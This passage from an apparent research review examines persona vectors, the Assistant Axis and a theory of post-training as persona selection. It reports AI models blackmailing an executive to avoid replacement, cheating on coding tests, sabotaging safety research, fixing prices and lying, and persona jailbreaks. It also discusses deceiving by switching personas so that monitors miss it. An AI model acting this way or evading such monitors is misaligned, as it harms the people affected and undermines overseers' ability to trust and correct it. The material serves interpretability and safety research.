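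For steering, the English axis worked almost as well as each language's own. Yoo and colleagues tested a persona jailbreak in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9% at the highest strength, with no significant difference between the two kinds of axis. When they steered away from the Assistant, the language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one. A developer could perhaps use the English axis for every language, but would need to set a separate threshold for each.

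Part of the difference between languages may come from how the experiment was done. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and nobody checked the translations. The tested model also fully played its role in 82% of responses in the languages with the most web text, but in only 38% in those with the least. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis from only the fully played responses, although the same trends appeared when they used all responses. Gemma and Llama showed similar trends, though Llama's were weaker.

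### Whether a role replaces the Assistant

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, so it discards whatever the Assistant and the other roles share. If a pirate had all the Assistant's features plus some of its own, only the additions would remain after the subtraction. Placing the Assistant and other roles at opposite ends of an axis therefore does not establish that a model has to stop being the Assistant to become someone else.

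In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for what the characters share. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a much smaller model, to compare its default Assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. They measured features on the tokens between turns and on the words "you" and "I", then steered with each feature to see what it did.

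After filtering, the assigned roles shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the Assistant at the three layers examined, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. A few features made the model behave like the Assistant or acknowledge being an AI. At the two later layers, these remained partly active during role-play but were absent from stories. This part of the evidence is limited because only seven such features remained after filtering at those layers.

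These results suggest that a model told to be a dog is still, to some extent, the Assistant playing a dog. Lu and colleagues similarly obtained their role vectors by instructing chat models to play characters. Their persona space may therefore largely map the parts the Assistant can play, and may be a poorer representation of the characters that a network writes about in a novel.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached Assistant from both role-play and stories, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. This mode sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion, even with no assigned role, and the Assistant's replies then became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered it immediately, whereas Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues regard it as a feature-level counterpart to drift along the Assistant Axis. If they are right,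 a model that has drifted may be absorbed in a performance without having switched characters.

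## February 2026: Anthropic's persona selection model

A month after Lu and colleagues described the Assistant Axis, Anthropic published Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a general theory of what the Assistant is. In this theory, a network learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. Writers who described language models as simulators had made similar claims since 2022. Marks and colleagues wanted to name the idea, collect the evidence for it and work out what it implies for developers.

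### Training as evidence about a character

According to the theory, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like such a character. For a set D of prompts *x* and answers *y*, the plausibility of a character *c* after training is

$$P(c\mid D)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}P(y\mid x,c)$$

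P(c) is the character's plausibility after pre-training, and the product measures how well the character predicts all the answers. The formula extends the earlier comparison of two possible assistants to every character the network can simulate.

The result is a distribution over possible Assistants, so the text of a conversation can still shift it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. Enough examples can make even a very implausible character the most likely one, as bad answers can in fine-tuning.

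The theory also accounts for some strange results of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. They trained another model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil Terminator from the first film, which is set in that year.

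Anthropic had seen something similar in Claude. In the company's announcement of the theory, Marks and colleagues report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. They suggest that the cheating implied a subversive or malicious character. When the training prompts asked for the cheating, as in inoculation prompting, the desire for world domination disappeared. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully on stage.

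Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach a model new things. For example, Claude has to learn Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools during post-training, because no persona in the pre-training text knows it. They also accept that a model can break character. A model told to repeat one word many times may eventually start producing text that resembles its pre-training data.

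Marks and colleagues also discuss mistakes that no ordinary person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it was, told the user that it was incorrect, then corrected itself. They noticed a strong bias towards answering "No" to such questions. Their best guess is that the network was trying to combine two ideas about the Assistant, that it says no to simple mathematical questions and that it is knowledgeable. A habit of starting with "No" would explain the mistake just as well. If the theory can explain every answer no person would give as a failed attempt to portray a humanlike character, such answers can't be evidence against it.

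The theory makes predictions that developers could test. For example, a model trained to keep its system prompt secret could either deny having one or admit to having one and decline to reveal it. The denial is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

### How the activation studies support the theory

Besides the features for sycophancy and secrecy, Marks and colleagues list others that are active for both the Assistant and characters in stories. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an "inner conflict" feature was active when the model faced an ethical dilemma and when it read about a character facing one. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts was active when the model withheld information and when it read stories about people concealing their feelings. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "panic" feature responded to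 threats to shut the model down and to descriptions of people panicking.

Anthropic found that a system prompt and fine-tuning could both move a model's activations along the same persona vector. A prompt doesn't change the weights, only the evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning can also be seen as giving the network evidence about the speaker.

This is suggestive, but different processes can produce the same activations. Grant and colleagues found that a model still learned to be evil after they removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector. Fine-tuning can therefore produce activations along a persona vector even when the training signal doesn't push directly along it, so a shared vector is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

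Marks and colleagues also say that the Assistant Axis provides "direct evidence" that post-training selects a region of an existing persona space. But Lu and colleagues only compared models before and after post-training, so they did not observe the selection as it happened. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed the process more closely by extracting persona vectors from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the fully trained model. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the traits appeared, and suppressed them most during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. Their experiments support this for individual traits, but do not show that the Assistant as a whole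 existed before post-training.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how models represent emotion, also claims to support the theory. Simple classifiers detected emotion as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. But a network needs to represent emotion to predict the text of novels, however it is trained later, so this result would be expected even if the Assistant were a collection of separate habits.

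Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, to give the Assistant better role models than HAL 9000. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested a related idea by training values into a persona from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the eventual gap appeared only after post-training that tied the Assistant to the prepared persona. If this holds for larger models, developers can prepare a persona during pre-training but will still need post-training to make the Assistant adopt it.

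### What the interpretability evidence may leave out

Marks and colleagues warn that representations reused from pre-training may just be easier to find, which could lead researchers to overestimate how much of a chat model comes from its base model. This might matter for OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, because the study's dictionary of latents came from a base model.

Some features appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which these were under 1% of the total. These features often relate to refusal, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

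A small share of features can still have a large effect. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, deleting a single direction stopped chat models from refusing most harmful requests. The number of new features is therefore a poor measure of how much of the Assistant's behaviour is new. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to measure how much of this learning happens, or to tell whether the new features extend the Assistant or belong to something else.

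### Whether anything outside the Assistant has goals

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred result. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour always comes from the Assistant.

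Marks and colleagues call one extreme the shoggoth view, after a tentacled monster from horror fiction. In this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, and it might stop in an unfamiliar situation. They call the opposite extreme the operating-system view, which is close to the strongest reading of janus's simulator essay. In this view, the network runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program, and all goals belong to the characters. Post-training can add simple restrictions, such as a filter for sexual content, but it can't add a new agent.

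The router view lies in between. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to enact. For example, if a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism could estimate how bored the user is and switch personas whenever the estimate got too high. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be much simpler than the personas, and its goal to be fairly predictable from the training. In reply to a reader of the essay, they agreed that routers could have any degree of sophistication.

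"The Persona Selection Model" also considers sources of agency that are more like characters. Another persona might be playing the Assistant and distorting the performance for its own ends. Or the network might be telling a story in which a helpful assistant is gradually corrupted, although the Assistant itself does not plan this.

The Assistant plausibly accounts for most of the agency in current models. Pre-training has already taught the network to simulate people with all kinds of goals, including helpful experts, and adapting this ability is probably easier than building a second source of goals. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into different kinds of limb instead of starting again each time.

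But networks can also learn to pursue goals without any human examples, as programs that taught themselves chess and Go did. The argument from reuse may therefore weaken as chat models get more reinforcement learning. Although post-training grew substantially in 2025, Marks and colleagues write that they did not find the theory less useful for predicting behaviour that year. They based this on their impression rather than a measurement.

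### Deception without a liar

Marks and colleagues describe how a system could deceive people even though none of its characters lies. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics.

The network could learn to simulate a version of Alice who knows the results and pretends not to. It could also simulate Alice most of the time and, when the Olympics come up, switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know. The user gets the same false impression of what the system knows in both cases.

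A persona vector for dishonesty could miss the second case. Suppose Alice's projection on the vector is 7 when she lies and 2 when she is honest, and the alarm goes off at 5. Alice would set it off when lying, but an honest Bob, also at 2, would not. The Assistant Axis might miss Bob too, since he could be as polite and helpful as Alice.

To catch the switch, a monitor would have to detect the change of persona or the mechanism that causes it. Testers could also look for signs that the system knows more than it admits, such as by asking about the medallists without mentioning the Olympics. A reader of the essay proposed building a model that deceives by switching personas and checking whether a detector trained on ordinary lies flags it. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that post-training produces such a switch by accident, but the bird-name and Terminator experiments suggest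 that fine-tuning can easily make a model's persona depend on the prompt.

This case limits an optimistic conclusion that Marks and colleagues draw about auditing. They expect that, if their theory is right, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which the network represents much as it represents them in human characters. Developers could then look for those traits inside the model, but this works only to the extent that the danger lies in a persona's traits.

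### The coin flip

Some of the essay's evidence comes from having Claude complete the user's side of a conversation. In one prompt, the user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program that works out how to poison a city's water supply. The user flips the coin, and the prompt ends just before the result.

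Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, with the rest going to other continuations. They tried 50 versions, pairing five tasks that Claude liked with five that it disliked and swapping which side of the coin stood for which task. Claude was systematically biased towards the task it preferred. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

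A fair coin would not favour the dice problem, and the speaker is the user, not the Assistant. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that standard post-training masks out the user's words, so it gives no direct information about what users tend to say. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected text that the Assistant was not writing.

That follow-up study also tested models with emergent misalignment, which had been fine-tuned on harmless user requests with bad assistant answers. The fine-tuning reduced the bias towards the harmless task and in some cases reversed it. The study separately measured which tasks the Assistant itself preferred. In all six instruction-tuned cases, these preferences predicted which tasks produced the most bias. Both results make it less likely that the models had merely learned to expect well-behaved users.

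Marks and colleagues think the result counts against treating a chat model as a pure predictor of text but does little to decide between the other views of agency. On the shoggoth view, the network has adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own. Supporters of the operating-system view can explain the result by saying that the Assistant's traits leak into other text. The network may also have learned to produce stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

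*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers some support for leakage. It asked models playing various characters which pieces of text they would claim as their own. For distinctive characters such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of their answers was how improbable the text was for that character compared with how improbable it was for the Assistant. The Assistant apparently remained a reference point while the model was playing someone else.

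A more direct test would be to assign the model another character during the coin flip. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured preferences among 500 tasks for fifteen prompted characters and the default Assistant in Gemma 3 27B. If the coin favoured whatever the assigned character liked, the bias would probably come from that persona. Even if it still favoured the Assistant's choice, that would not prove that a separate agent exists, because Danilov and colleagues found that some of the Assistant's features were still active during role-play.

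The Assistant's own random choices can be biased too. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models favoured the activities they preferred while presenting the choice as random. Some could use a tool that returned the time, and they often decided how to interpret the number after seeing it. Bias, measured by *r*, was 0.53 with this tool and 0.14 with a fair coin-flip tool, where heads naturally means the first option. The models might instead have been choosing what they thought best for the user. In either case the Assistant is misdescribing its own choice, so the persona selection model can explain this bias more easily than the bias in the user's turn.

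### Objections and replies

One commenter in the essay's forum discussion objected that its evidence could have seemed to fit even if the results had been the opposite. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on insecure code had left models well behaved, supporters could have said that the network had correctly inferred a careless programmer. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

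One of the three authors replied that the code in Betley and colleagues' dataset doesn't look careless. The assistant fills in a few missing lines, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. He estimates that in about a sixth of the examples, the assistant gives everyone full access to a file without being asked. Marks and colleagues claim only that such training makes malicious behaviour more common, not that it makes most answers malicious.

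The disagreement depends partly on how quickly the evidence adds up. Suppose careless programmers are a thousand times as common as saboteurs, but leave a vulnerability in one answer out of three, whereas saboteurs leave one in every answer. Each vulnerable answer then triples the odds that the programmer is a saboteur, so after seven in a row the odds have risen 2,187-fold and a saboteur is more likely. If a careless programmer would also have made every one of these mistakes, careless programmers would still be a thousand times as likely. The reply is therefore reasonable for this dataset, but it relies on a judgement its authors made about the code after seeing the result. The commenter conceded that the archaic bird names were harder to explain away.

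Another critic, Bostock, accepts the theory for current models but doubts that it will make much more capable ones safe. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock argues that the training text contains no real superintelligence for a model to imitate, so reinforcement learning would have to extend Claude's character into situations no human has faced. Bostock adds that reinforcement learning works quite differently from the way people develop their values. A friendly Claude controlling a robot would not kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine, because human judgements cover that case. Bostock thinks they would not cover a superintelligence's choices, and that its values could end up different from those people would have reached themselves.

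One reply to Bostock was that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. Another was that traits strengthened throughout training should mostly persist, so the greater danger is a persona that already resents its work and hides this until it has enough power. Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, partly because they also worry about resentment. Hidden resentment would be a trait of the Assistant, so a suitable reading of its activations might detect it. The second reply doesn't fully answer Bostock, since a kind persona could persist and still have no good basis for judging an unfamiliar choice.

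A third objection, also from the forum, was that heavy reinforcement learning could change the Assistant itself until it no longer resembled any persona in the training text. The commenter drew on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which training gradually alters what a model counts as honest because strict honesty interferes with its tasks. The goals remain the Assistant's and no separate agent appears, but the Assistant can no longer be distinguished from the network. Marks and colleagues restated this possibility with their comparison to forelimbs, which can change greatly while keeping a common origin. A persona vector for honesty could become misleading in such a model, so developers would need to extract it again as training went on and check the judge's scores against what people mean by honesty.

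## 2025 to 2026: outside tests and use on the labs' own models

Researchers outside Anthropic have extracted persona vectors from many open models. The procedure usually yields a direction that changes behaviour, but it is less reliable for separating similar traits or finding faults that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic has used related readings on Claude in research and in pre-release audits.

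### A survey of 53 traits

Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits but used them mainly to map persona space. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested how far each of 53 trait vectors could change the behaviour of two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered how a clinician treats patients, how a teacher treats young children, how an AI agent carries out tasks, and general manner. The researchers added each vector at strengths up to 2.5, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

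A trait counted as natural if the model scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if it started below 70 and steering barely changed the score, or if the model never produced usable examples of it.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B (steerable / natural / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (steerable / natural / intractable) |
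|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General manner | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (without "evil") |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering produced the largest increases in habits that the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable. Six of those were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was.

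The scale explains part of this pattern. A trait that scores 95 before steering can gain at most 5 points, so it can't count as steerable however well its vector works. Subtracting the vector would test such traits better, but Zeng and colleagues did not do so systematically. They also did not try random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model rather than from the vector's specific effect on the trait.

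The researchers found that they could predict each label from the model's ordinary answers, which takes little computation. These predictions matched the full procedure's labels for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. The full procedure takes about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor. Because the predictions don't use activations, the vectors add rather little to this kind of classification.

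The "evil" vector was harder to extract because gpt-oss-20b refused whenever the system prompt contained the word, which left no evil answers to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a public variant of the model fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, its average evil score rose as high as 61.6. The spread around that average was 44 points, close to the largest possible on this scale, so most answers were probably either very evil or not evil at all.

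When the steered model still refused, the refusal began in its written reasoning, which identified that the response was heading towards harmful content and changed course. A measurement taken before a reasoning model starts to write may therefore predict its final answer poorly.

The scores also depend on the judge. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, and half the answers it graded were its own. When it graded answers from a third model, its scores for three traits followed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's, but this cannot rule out leniency towards its own answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a judge that agreed closely with people, but they warn that a judge may still have systematic preferences about how a trait should be expressed.

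### Separating similar traits

A developer who wants a warm chatbot that doesn't flatter people needs separate vectors for warmth and sycophancy. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tries to separate them by orthogonalisation, which removes from one vector the part that lies along the other, much as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from activations. When the two vectors point in similar directions, little remains, and noise in the data could account for much of it. In the earlier example, removing the part of (4, 3) that lies along (3, 4) reduced the vector's length from 5 to 1.4.

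In the study's data, orthogonalisation made warmth and sycophancy easier to tell apart, but hardly any examples fell in the region for warmth without sycophancy. The researchers think some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. If so, fixing the problem requires better examples, because no calculation on the vectors can recover a distinction the examples don't contain.

Sycophancy may also overlap with being outgoing. In preliminary results from four small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector and had little relation to conscientiousness. This suggests that a sycophancy monitor could give high readings for a chatbot that is merely chatty. The comparison used only cosine similarity, so it doesn't show that making a model more outgoing also makes it flatter people.

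Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in their crosscoder for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose that was among the ten closest to the evil vector and the ten closest to the hallucination vector. They suggest that it may be a general feature for role-playing, which is plausible because a prompt that tells a model to be evil asks it to play a role. If part of the evil vector represents theatrical writing, a monitor using it might flag a villain's monologue more readily than malice in plain language.

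### Whether personality vectors add up

*PERSONA* (2026), Feng and colleagues' study of the Big Five personality dimensions, offers the best evidence that traits can be combined by arithmetic. The researchers steered a model, then gave it an adapted version of the BFI-44, a standard personality questionnaire. For almost every vector, the score changed steadily as they varied the steering strength from −1 to 2. The exception was "dependable", perhaps because the model was already conscientious. That explanation would fit Zeng and colleagues' finding that defaults are hard to strengthen.

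Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. Feng and colleagues also found that "outgoing" minus "solitary" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" did alone, but this is much weaker evidence. The two traits are opposites, so their vectors should point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose that each has length one and that their cosine similarity is −0.8. The length of their difference is then

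$$\sqrt{1+1+2\times 0.8}\approx 1.90$$

so subtracting "solitary" would be almost the same as doubling the dose of "outgoing".

Other researchers have had less success. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Bhandari and colleagues found that the directions for the Big Five personality traits were geometrically dependent on one another. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that the vectors interfered with one another when they were simply combined. The researchers reduced the interference by training the vectors in sequence, with each one adjusted for the changes made by the earlier ones.

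In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), directions for the Big Five traits were useful for detecting personality, but their effect on behaviour depended strongly on context. When a prompt explicitly described a personality, the description consistently overrode the effect of the direction. The researchers suggest that a single direction may not capture a Big Five trait well because each trait averages over many different habits.

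Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen, adding both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait dominated, and in the other 40, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for each trait alone. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of these pairs. Natural traits are already part of the model's ordinary behaviour, so it's not surprising that no pair containing one failed in this way.

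Some failures may come from too much steering rather than from a conflict between the traits. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding one, and adding two that point the same way moves it twice as far. Replacing the second vector with a random one would help distinguish these explanations. The problem mainly affects steering, because a monitor can read several traits without changing the activations.

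### Reasoning models and changes of role

The extraction procedure has also worked on a model that reasons before it answers. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using contrasting prompts such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The researchers averaged activations only over the text after the reasoning. When they added the vector for an "arbiter" persona during the reasoning, the model in their example stopped once it had committed to a solution. A vector taken from final answers can evidently affect the reasoning too, although one example isn't enough to establish how reliably.

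Changes of role are a greater problem for monitoring. Researchers usually extract a trait's vector while the model is its default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tested vectors extracted while the model was playing other personas. The model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently in different personas, and the vectors varied in how well they worked for steering and detection. A monitor built for the default Assistant might therefore become less accurate as the model drifts away from that persona, which is when a developer would most need the monitor. Extracting vectors under many personas could help, but the developer would have to guess which personas the model might adopt.

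### Finding faults without knowing what they are

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests whether Anthropic's evil vector can detect emergent misalignment as it develops. The researchers rebuilt the vector from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses. At intervals during fine-tuning, they used 20 prompts to measure how far the model had moved along the vector, and predicted misalignment from that movement. One version of the detector missed 14.7% of misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the others.

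Suppose a developer tests 1,000 checkpoints, of which 10 are misaligned. At these error rates, the detector would catch eight or nine of the misaligned checkpoints and raise about 83 false alarms. A developer could use the alarms to choose which checkpoints to test more thoroughly, but too many are false to justify stopping training automatically on an alarm alone.

A detector that combined seven directions made a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than the evil vector did. The same researchers designed the detector and rebuilt the evil vector for the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, several directions should work better than one if misalignment can take several forms, as OpenAI's experiments suggest.

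*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports the clearest failure of persona vectors. It compares two sets of training text for each of seven false claims. For one set, the researchers instructed a model to assert the claim and never qualify it, and training on this set caused misalignment. They ran both sets through Qwen3.6-27B and measured projections onto eight persona vectors. These vectors had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two sets for every claim.

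Even the sycophancy reading may reflect how the researchers obtained the text rather than the harm it caused, because a model that asserts whatever it is told to is already being compliant. A vector can evidently identify open displays of a trait with perfect accuracy and still fail to pick out harmful training data. The researchers add that a monitor built for eight chosen traits cannot flag another trait that nobody anticipated.

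Concealed traits are another difficulty. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) explains that deception probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it writes, so they depend on the model knowing that it is lying. A more direct test of persona vectors would be to train a model to hide malice behind kind answers, then check whether its reading on the evil vector still rises. The experiments above do not answer that question.

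### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's most detailed public study of this kind on its own model is about emotions rather than personality. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Runjin Chen and Jack Lindsey, who also worked on persona vectors, are among the co-authors.

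Claude first wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from its 50th token onwards, then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

They also removed from each vector the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. The method resembles persona vector extraction but contrasts each emotion with all the others instead of with its opposite.

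The researchers changed only a number in a prompt to check that the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user claimed to have taken a larger, more dangerous dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" reading just before Claude's reply rose and the "calm" reading fell.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions another part of the evidence, the identification of emotions in stories. Claude had been told not to name the emotion in each story, but a story about a desperate man still contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The researchers repeated the procedure with fixed word vectors, which ignore context, and could still identify the emotions in new stories. They did not test Claude itself. Their result weakens the case that identifying these emotions reveals a rich internal concept, but it doesn't explain the Tylenol test or the effects of steering.

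In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Steering it with a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail in this test.

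Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude programming tasks with tests it could pass only by cheating. When they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example without steering, the "desperate" reading rose as Claude's attempts failed and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests.

In some of the steered transcripts, Claude reasoned calmly and then cheated, with no visible sign of emotion. This is a good reason to read activations as well as text, although the researchers had added the desperation artificially. It is not yet known how often an unsteered model cheats with a high "desperate" reading while its text stays equally calm.

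The vectors would also be awkward to use as alarms because they aren't specific to the Assistant, so a monitor would have to distinguish Claude's situation from somebody else's. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" reading first rose when Claude read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion probes over transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning, most of the strongest readings came from role-play, other intentionally emotional text, or content in the prompt.

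The emotions do not fall on a simple scale from safe to dangerous. Adding happiness or sadness made blackmail less common, while removing nervousness made it more common. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with stronger anger Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but made Claude more sycophantic in another test.

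The researchers also used the vectors to examine how post-training had changed Claude. Just before answering, the post-trained model had higher readings than the base model for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy", and lower ones for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90), so post-training seems to have altered Claude's general manner, not only its response to difficult situations.

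### Readings in Anthropic's audits

Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic builds and monitors activation probes during its pre-release audits. The probes target traits that researchers choose in advance, such as deception and evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test). A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluation awareness affects whether the other results can be trusted, even though it isn't a character trait in the usual sense.

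Anthropic describes these audits in system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section called "Alignment-related persona traits". The section follows others on whistleblowing and sycophancy in a series about behaviour, so its title is not evidence that Anthropic used persona vectors. As Marks and colleagues note, the card also reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the base model still worked well on the finished one, which supports one assumption behind the method.

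Later cards include more work on activations. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic lists monitoring feature activations as a follow-up to cases where the model deceived by omission, for instance by leaving out concerning information about the company. This is narrower than a general check of character because the auditors already had particular answers to explain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output.

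In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used emotion probes to help assess the model's welfare. It also measured when the model was aware of being evaluated but did not say so, and inhibited the internal representations of that awareness. This lets auditors check whether a model behaves worse when it is less able to recognise a test.

Anthropic also monitored samples from the model's post-training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, an automated system did this using sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. This is close to what Anthropic proposed for persona vectors in 2025, but it uses features from a learned dictionary rather than differences between mean activations.

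Peiris (2026) points out that the Mythos Preview card uses both emotion vectors and sparse-autoencoder features but doesn't report them together for the episodes that matter most for alignment. The emotion vectors might track states that drive the behaviour, or they might be a simplified view, in human emotional terms, of a richer representation of the situation. The difference matters for an audit because reducing "desperation" would be a much better remedy in the first case than in the second. Peiris suggests applying the emotion probes to the episodes in which the model strategically concealed something.

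In its published work, OpenAI has also studied persona latents in its own models, but as research. Sofroniew and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues that examines expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposes fine-tuning to reduce them. That study addresses a similar problem, but measuring what a model expresses is different from auditing its activations.

### Live conversations

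In August 2025, Anthropic suggested using persona vectors to monitor users' conversations. Its April 2026 paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* still described measuring emotion vectors during training or deployment as a "potential application". The paper suggested that a spike in the vectors for desperation or panic could prompt a closer look at the model's output, and that this might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours because desperation can arise in many situations.

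*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, describes the monitoring of internal activations as research-stage and reports that no vendor offers it to business customers as an API product. This does not rule out a laboratory running activation probes privately, for example to catch dangerous requests. In the Anthropic publications described here, the company reads activations in research, in training and in audits before release. None of them reports that it runs persona vectors on users' live conversations.

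## Where the papers' language and methods come from

When Anthropic announced persona vectors, forum writers had been describing language models as simulators of characters for three years, and researchers had been steering models with vectors for two. The laboratories' citations, wording and methods partly support the idea that they took their language from the forums and their mathematics from the steering papers, but it is easy to read too much into each kind of evidence.

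### What citations, wording and methods can prove

A citation shows that the authors knew of a work by the time they published and thought it relevant to a particular sentence. It does not show that they got the idea there, because researchers often add references after finishing their experiments. A missing citation proves even less. Suppose a team is as likely as not to have taken an idea from a forum post, and that teams who do so cite the post 30% of the time. If the team's paper doesn't cite it, the probability that the team used it falls only from 50% to about 41%:

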